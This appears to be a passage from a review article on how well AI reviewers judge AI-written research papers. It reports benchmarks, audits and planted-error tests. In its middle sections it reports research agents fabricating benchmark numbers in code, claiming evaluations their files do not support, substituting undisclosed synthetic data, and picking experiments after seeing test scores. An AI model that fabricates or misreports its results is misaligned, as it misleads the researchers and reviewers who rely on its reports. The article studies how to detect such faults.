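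In Beel and colleagues' test, same-model review clearly failed at the idea stage. GPT-4o proposed ideas, searched the literature and then judged whether each idea was novel. It labelled several established techniques as novel, including micro-batching, which splits training data into small groups to process in turn. Beel and colleagues attribute the poor judgements to simple keyword searches. A different model with the same search results might have made the same mistake, or it might have already known the technique. Beel and colleagues compare the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry, though they also consider the system a significant step forward. The test covered a single topic with one simple algorithm.

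The company Intology reports that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading language-processing conference with a higher bar than a workshop. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the rebuttal, so the acceptance is evidence about Zochi and its human helpers together. Experts blindly rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses for 11 research goals, but they were rating proposals, not finished papers.

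Other claims of human-level quality rest on model judges. *AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose papers "approach human-level quality". A panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini models compared each generated paper with a published human paper on the same subject, scoring the difference from −3 to 3. To validate the panel, Tang and colleagues gave five models 32 pairs of ICLR submissions, and the models' choices matched the conference's decisions every time.

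A perfect record is hard to reconcile with the o4-mini reviewer's balanced accuracy of 0.66, or with how often human committees disagree. The models may have seen some of the ICLR decisions in training, or the pairs may have been unusually easy to separate. The validation also used papers written by people, so it doesn't show how the panel judges papers written by a model.

### An AI reviewer ahead of the best human reviewer

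*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of AI reviewers. Most earlier tests compared scores or decisions, but in this one 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and could open the supplementary files and code.

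The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether the correct ones mattered, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that mattered. 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from that top human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made.

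The comparison sets a high standard by using the best human reviewer of each paper, but it probably favoured the models in two ways. The instructions limited each AI review to five criticisms, and the average was 4.2, whereas human reviews averaged 8.8. A human reviewer who added minor points at the end would therefore score a lower percentage. The AI reviewers also had to attach quotations from the paper, code or literature to each claim, which should help them on the evidence test. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top human reviewer, but they scored higher because their correct ones more often mattered and came with evidence.

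The scientists also identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. Three explain most of the incorrect criticisms: limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over several files, and treating minor issues as serious. Two AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer would add less than a second person. Kim, Yoon and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers rather than replace them.

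LLM reviewers' scores on human-written papers are less impressive than their criticisms. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three current models reviewed 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. None reproduced the human distinction between ordinary accepted papers and the few chosen for talks, and Gemini gave some rejected papers comparatively high scores. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT reviewer's scores correlated at 0.62 with the human average but were too high overall. Its scores separated accepted from rejected ICLR papers by 0.87 points. Human scores separated them by 1.53, but the area chairs had seen those scores when they decided which papers to accept. Llama and Qwen reviewers' scores hardly separated the two groups.

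### Why skill on human papers may not carry over

A reviewer can write excellent criticisms and still give a score that is too high. The 45 scientists rated the points that reviewers raised, so their ratings provide little information about the flaws the reviewers missed and none about the scores they would have given. All 82 papers were eventually published in *Nature* or a sister journal, so the study could not measure how often an AI reviewer approves a paper that deserves rejection. This error is the one that matters for a research system that uses its internal score to decide when to stop.

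The cues that work on human papers may also fail on machine-written ones. Suppose a reviewer's score is the average of a paper's substance and its presentation as the reviewer sees it, each out of 10. Among human authors the two tend to go together, because careful people usually take care over both.

| Paper | Substance | Presentation | Reviewer's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak human paper | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
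| Strong human paper | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Weak machine-written paper | 4 | 8 | 6 | +2 |

In this example, the reviewer scores every human paper correctly, so validating it on conference submissions would reveal no error. It scores the machine-written paper two points too high because a language model can write a fluent, complete-looking manuscript around a thin experiment. Agent Laboratory's figures fit this pattern, since its internal reviewer rated clarity above every other quality. But the students also disagreed with the reviewer about clarity, so for the example to explain these figures, the reviewer would have to mistake a standard format for clear writing.

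Machine-written papers also contain faults that are rare in conference submissions, such as reports of training runs that never happened, so a test on human papers may barely measure whether a reviewer notices them. The test also cannot measure how many errors a reviewer would miss in papers written by the same model, because human authors do not share the reviewer's weights.

*LLM-REVal* provides some direct evidence that simulated reviewers treat machine-written and human papers differently. When its reviewer model scored one of each on the same keyword, the machine-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%, although the research agent had only predicted the results in the machine-written papers. Some of the human papers had been accepted by ICLR. That is a serious mismatch, but the simulated reviewers could not know that the results were predictions, and people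 given the same PDFs might have missed it too.

The two papers graded by Kirgis and colleagues suggest the opposite. A same-model reviewer criticised these machine-written papers much as experts did, and gave the right verdict but not the right grade. Skill in finding faults may therefore carry over better than skill in scoring. To test this, researchers would need to collect papers from one system that blind human judges rate from bad to good, and check whether the internal reviewer's scores rise with the human ones. None of the systems above has yet produced enough good papers to fill the upper half of that range.

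## Reviewing the manuscript alone or with its code and logs

Most of the internal reviewers described so far read only the manuscript. If a paper reports training runs that never happened, such a reviewer may be unable to tell, because nothing in the text contradicts the claim. In artifact-aware review, the reviewer can also open the code, logs and result files. It may still run on the same model as the author, but it can check the author's account against those files.

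### Checking a claim against a file

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 0.91 and the result file contains 0.84. A reviewer with only the manuscript has to judge whether 0.91 is plausible, and a copy of the author's model will probably accept it. A reviewer that also has the file only has to notice that the two numbers differ. Independent evidence can therefore partly substitute for an independent reviewer, though how much depends on the flaw.

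| Flaw | What the files contain | Can a same-model reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The paper reports a number that the code never produced | A different number, or none | Yes, by comparing the two |
| The paper describes seven runs and omits three bad ones | Logs of ten runs | Yes, if it counts them |
| The code puts scans of one patient in both the training and the test data | The line of code that splits the data | Only if it reads the line correctly |
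| The paper compares a tuned method with an untuned baseline | Code and numbers that match the paper | Only if it knows that the comparison is unfair |

In the third case, the author may have believed that a library function keeps each patient's scans together. A copy of the same model can read the same line and make the same mistake. A reviewer that can execute code has an advantage over one that can only read it, because it can run the code and list any patients who appear in both sets. In the fourth case the files don't help, because the experiment was badly designed but ran exactly as the paper describes.

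The research agent also writes most of the files. Zhang and colleagues examined one paper by Kimi Code whose code contained invented benchmark figures and produced its "results" by sampling numbers around them. A reviewer that only compared the paper with its result files could have found that they agreed. It would have had to read the code to see that no model had produced the numbers.

### ResearchArena's three evaluations

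The three ResearchArena agents used artifact-aware review to score each other's papers. Zhang and colleagues also ran all 117 papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which sees only the manuscript, and then audited the papers and files themselves.

| Author | Manuscript only | With the workspace | Change | Paper doesn't match its files | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | −0.85 | 31% | 26% |
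| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | −0.42 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | −0.86 | 77% | 82% |

The Stanford tool, reading only the manuscripts, scored Claude Code's papers level with human work. It gave 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025 an average of 5.42, after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. But it barely distinguished accepted human papers, which averaged 5.59, from rejected ones, which averaged 5.34. Human reviewers' scores for the same two groups were 1.52 points apart. The tool's written reviews were also less favourable to Claude Code's papers than its scores were. Zhang and colleagues read every review and classed the recommendation as favourable for 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with about 60% of human submissions.

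For the artifact-aware reviews, each agent had instructions to compare every number in the paper's tables with the result file, check that the logs came from real training runs, and confirm that the code did what the paper described. A fake citation or a mismatched number was grounds for automatic rejection. Kimi Code's highest-scoring paper in the manuscript-only reviews, on privacy in compressed models, fell from 5.3 to zero in the artifact-aware reviews, which means that all three agents gave it the lowest possible score.

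Reviewers with access to a paper's files did not always act on what the files showed. In a paper on compiler optimisation, Claude Code claimed to have run an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. The three reviewer agents could see this and still gave the paper an average score of 5.33, well above the 4.60 that Claude Code's papers usually received.

The drop in scores is weak evidence about the value of access to the files, because the reviewers and the rubric changed too. The Stanford tool follows ICLR's scale, where Zhang and colleagues put the acceptance line at 6, while the agents' rubric allowed only even scores and put acceptance at 8. The choice of agents mattered even more. Kimi Code, the most lenient of the three, scored the papers about 0.8 points higher with the files than the Stanford tool did without them. If it had been the only reviewer with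 the files, access would have appeared to raise scores. Isolating the effect of access would require the same three agents to score the papers with the same rubric but no workspace.

When the reviewer saw only the manuscript, Codex's papers on topics that need graphics processors scored 0.61 points above its other papers, and Kimi Code's scored 0.20 above. When the reviewer could also see the workspace, Codex's advantage disappeared and Kimi Code's papers on these topics scored 0.50 below its others. A uniformly stricter reviewer would have lowered both groups equally, so severity alone does not easily explain the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these fields are easier to write about convincingly but that their experiments fail more often, which a reviewer discovers only in the code.

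In the human audit, two of the researchers examined each paper together. Their mismatch figures, from 5% to 77%, include wrong settings as well as wrong results, so they don't measure how often data was invented. The auditors had read the AI reviews first, which may have led them to some of the problems. They concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. This was their own judgement, but it is consistent with the artifact-aware scores, where no paper averaged more than 6.

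Codex's papers are the best example of how a paper can match its files and still be poorly supported. Only 5% of them disagreed with their files, but the auditors judged that 41% rested on too little evidence. One tested a single pretrained image model on one small dataset. The audit also found that the Stanford tool and the agents both rewarded papers for being honest about negative results, even though they saw different evidence. Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count this honesty as a strength.

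### Auditing two systems from their logs

A cleaner test of access keeps the reviewer the same and changes only what it can read. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) ran this test for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and selecting results after seeing their test performance.

They first checked whether Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 fall into these traps. The systems had to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task invented so that nothing in a model's training data would help. Asked to pick four benchmarks from a list of 20, Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of the list's order. AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers when the prompt included the best known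 results, and 18% when it did not.

Neither Agent Laboratory nor AI Scientist-v2 trained on test data. However, AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of 20 runs where deliberately corrupted labels should have kept accuracy at 80% or below. It had replaced the supplied data with smaller or synthetic datasets, and its papers did not always mention this. Luo and colleagues also found that the systems chose metrics arbitrarily, with Agent Laboratory's choice depending on which metric the prompt listed first, but they found no deliberate misuse.

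The fourth pitfall involves the internal reviewer, since in both systems a language model picks the experiment to build on. Luo and colleagues gave the model five candidate experiments and then reversed their test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. AI Scientist-v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. In Agent Laboratory the share rose from 1% to 10%. The reviewer had too much evidence here, because a model that selects between experiments shouldn't see the test scores, although an auditor who checks the finished paper needs them.

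Luo and colleagues then built an auditor on Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it 200 projects for each pitfall, half of them flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor read either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
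| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did no better than guessing, finding 47% of the flaws with an F1 of 0.48. When it also had the code and logs, it found 78% and F1 rose to 0.75. The auditor ran on a Google model, and AI Scientist-v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write its code, so the review of that system was at least partly cross-model. Even an auditor built on another developer's model was therefore of little use without the code and logs. Luo and colleagues did not test an auditor built on the research agent's own model, so their results don't show whether it would gain as much from those files.

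The study's design partly explains the size of the gain. Data leakage hardly ever occurred naturally, so Luo and colleagues planted it by editing the code and logs. If they left the manuscript unchanged, an auditor reading only the manuscript could not have found the leakage. Luo and colleagues also overstate the statistics. They report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four pitfalls, but with 200 verdicts in each condition, the accuracies for benchmark choice give a p-value of about 0.002, which is still significant.

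A false-alarm rate of 30% would be a burden in practice. If one project in ten had a particular pitfall, only about 22% of the auditor's alarms would be correct.

### Planted errors and instructions to verify

A reviewer may not check the material it has. In several tests from 2026, researchers planted errors in human-written papers and counted how many the AI reviewers found. These reviewers had no research files, but a manuscript contains some evidence of its own errors, such as a table that contradicts the abstract.

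Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR submissions and had two older open-weight models review them. With an ordinary prompt, the models found 12.1% of the errors. They found 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the claims about figures against the images. Under the ordinary prompt, both models found fewer errors and gave higher scores when they received the figures as well as the text. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had never received.

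Zubeldia and colleagues tested newer models on 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. Four of their reviewers ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so comparing them can separate the effect of tools from that of instructions. Two were single calls to the model, and the other two used Claude Code, which could run programs and download cited papers.

| Claude Opus 4.7 as reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
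|---|---|---|
| Single call, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Single call, detailed checking instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, detailed checking instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |

When given a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code found fewer errors than the single call, despite having tools. In the astrophysics runs, it only read the paper and replied. Detailed instructions raised its detection rate by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning, and with them it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts in astrophysics. A single call given the same instructions did worse than Claude Code on mathematics and numbers in astrophysics, but the tools made no clear difference in machine learning.

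In the astrophysics runs, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, even with detailed instructions. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, always fetches the sources, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with Claude Code's 26.7%. In machine learning the difference disappeared, apparently because the models already knew much of the literature. The astrophysics result suggests that a research system should run its most important checks automatically instead of leaving them to the reviewer's discretion. Skepthical's overall lead was small, with GPT-5.5 coming within two points of it in both fields when given a concise version of the instructions.

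Most of the systems raised few false alarms on papers without planted errors, except in their complaints about mathematics. Among the leading systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Language models also judged whether each review had found the planted error, so favouritism is a concern here too. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and included a test for overlap between the judges' and reviewers' model families. All three judges agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts, and a single biased judge could not have changed those outcomes. A Claude model then rechecked about a third of the verdicts against the full paper and reversed 2.7% of all verdicts. Favouritism by a single judge is therefore unlikely to explain differences of 30 points. Using three judges is a weaker safeguard for Skepthical, which uses models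 from all three companies and so shares a family with every judge.

The benchmark also contains an accidental case of a model reviewing its own errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the reviewers, planted the mistakes in the machine-learning papers, while a Claude model planted those in the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions, Gemini's detection rate was 13.8 percentage points higher in machine learning than in astrophysics, and GPT-5.5's was 19.8 points higher. Gemini's smaller difference could mean that it is worse at finding its own mistakes, but the fields differ in other ways and each rate has a margin of error of about six points. Gemini also planted the errors on purpose, so they were not misconceptions.

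### More reviewers and missing information

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found the most (71), and Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, found the fewest (30). Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors, but all the general-purpose models together found 91. Song's second Claude session did find a few new errors, but both experiments favour adding a different model over repeating the same one.

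The totals favor reviewers that comment a lot. Litvak used a language model to match comments to errors and only spot-checked the results. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the unmatched comments were right.

Adding the two commercial tools raised the number of errors caught to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant. A reviewer who has only the manuscript has to notice such an omission without any cue in the text. Research files should help most with these errors if the files are complete, because a reviewer could see, for example, that the log lists twelve measures and the paper mentions only four.

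All these detection rates may be too high for real papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 inserted contradictions did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, which could make them easier to detect.

### How many planted errors people find

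Human reviewers also miss most planted errors. In a trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, the results of which were published in 2008, about 600 reviewers received papers with nine major errors inserted in each. On the first paper they found about three on average, or a third. Alharbi's models found a smaller share, Claude Code with a one-sentence prompt found about the same share, and the best current systems find roughly twice that share.

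The comparison is loose. The *BMJ* errors were flaws in the methods of medical studies, while Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors that a reader can locate and check objectively, such as a wrong sign or percentages that add up to more than 100. A model that writes 51 comments on a paper also has more chances to hit a planted error than a journal reviewer, who has limited time and doesn't usually write that many.

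Journals also rarely rely on one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently find a third of the errors, together they find 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%, about the same share as GPT-5.5 found alone in Litvak's test. Real reviewers would find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.
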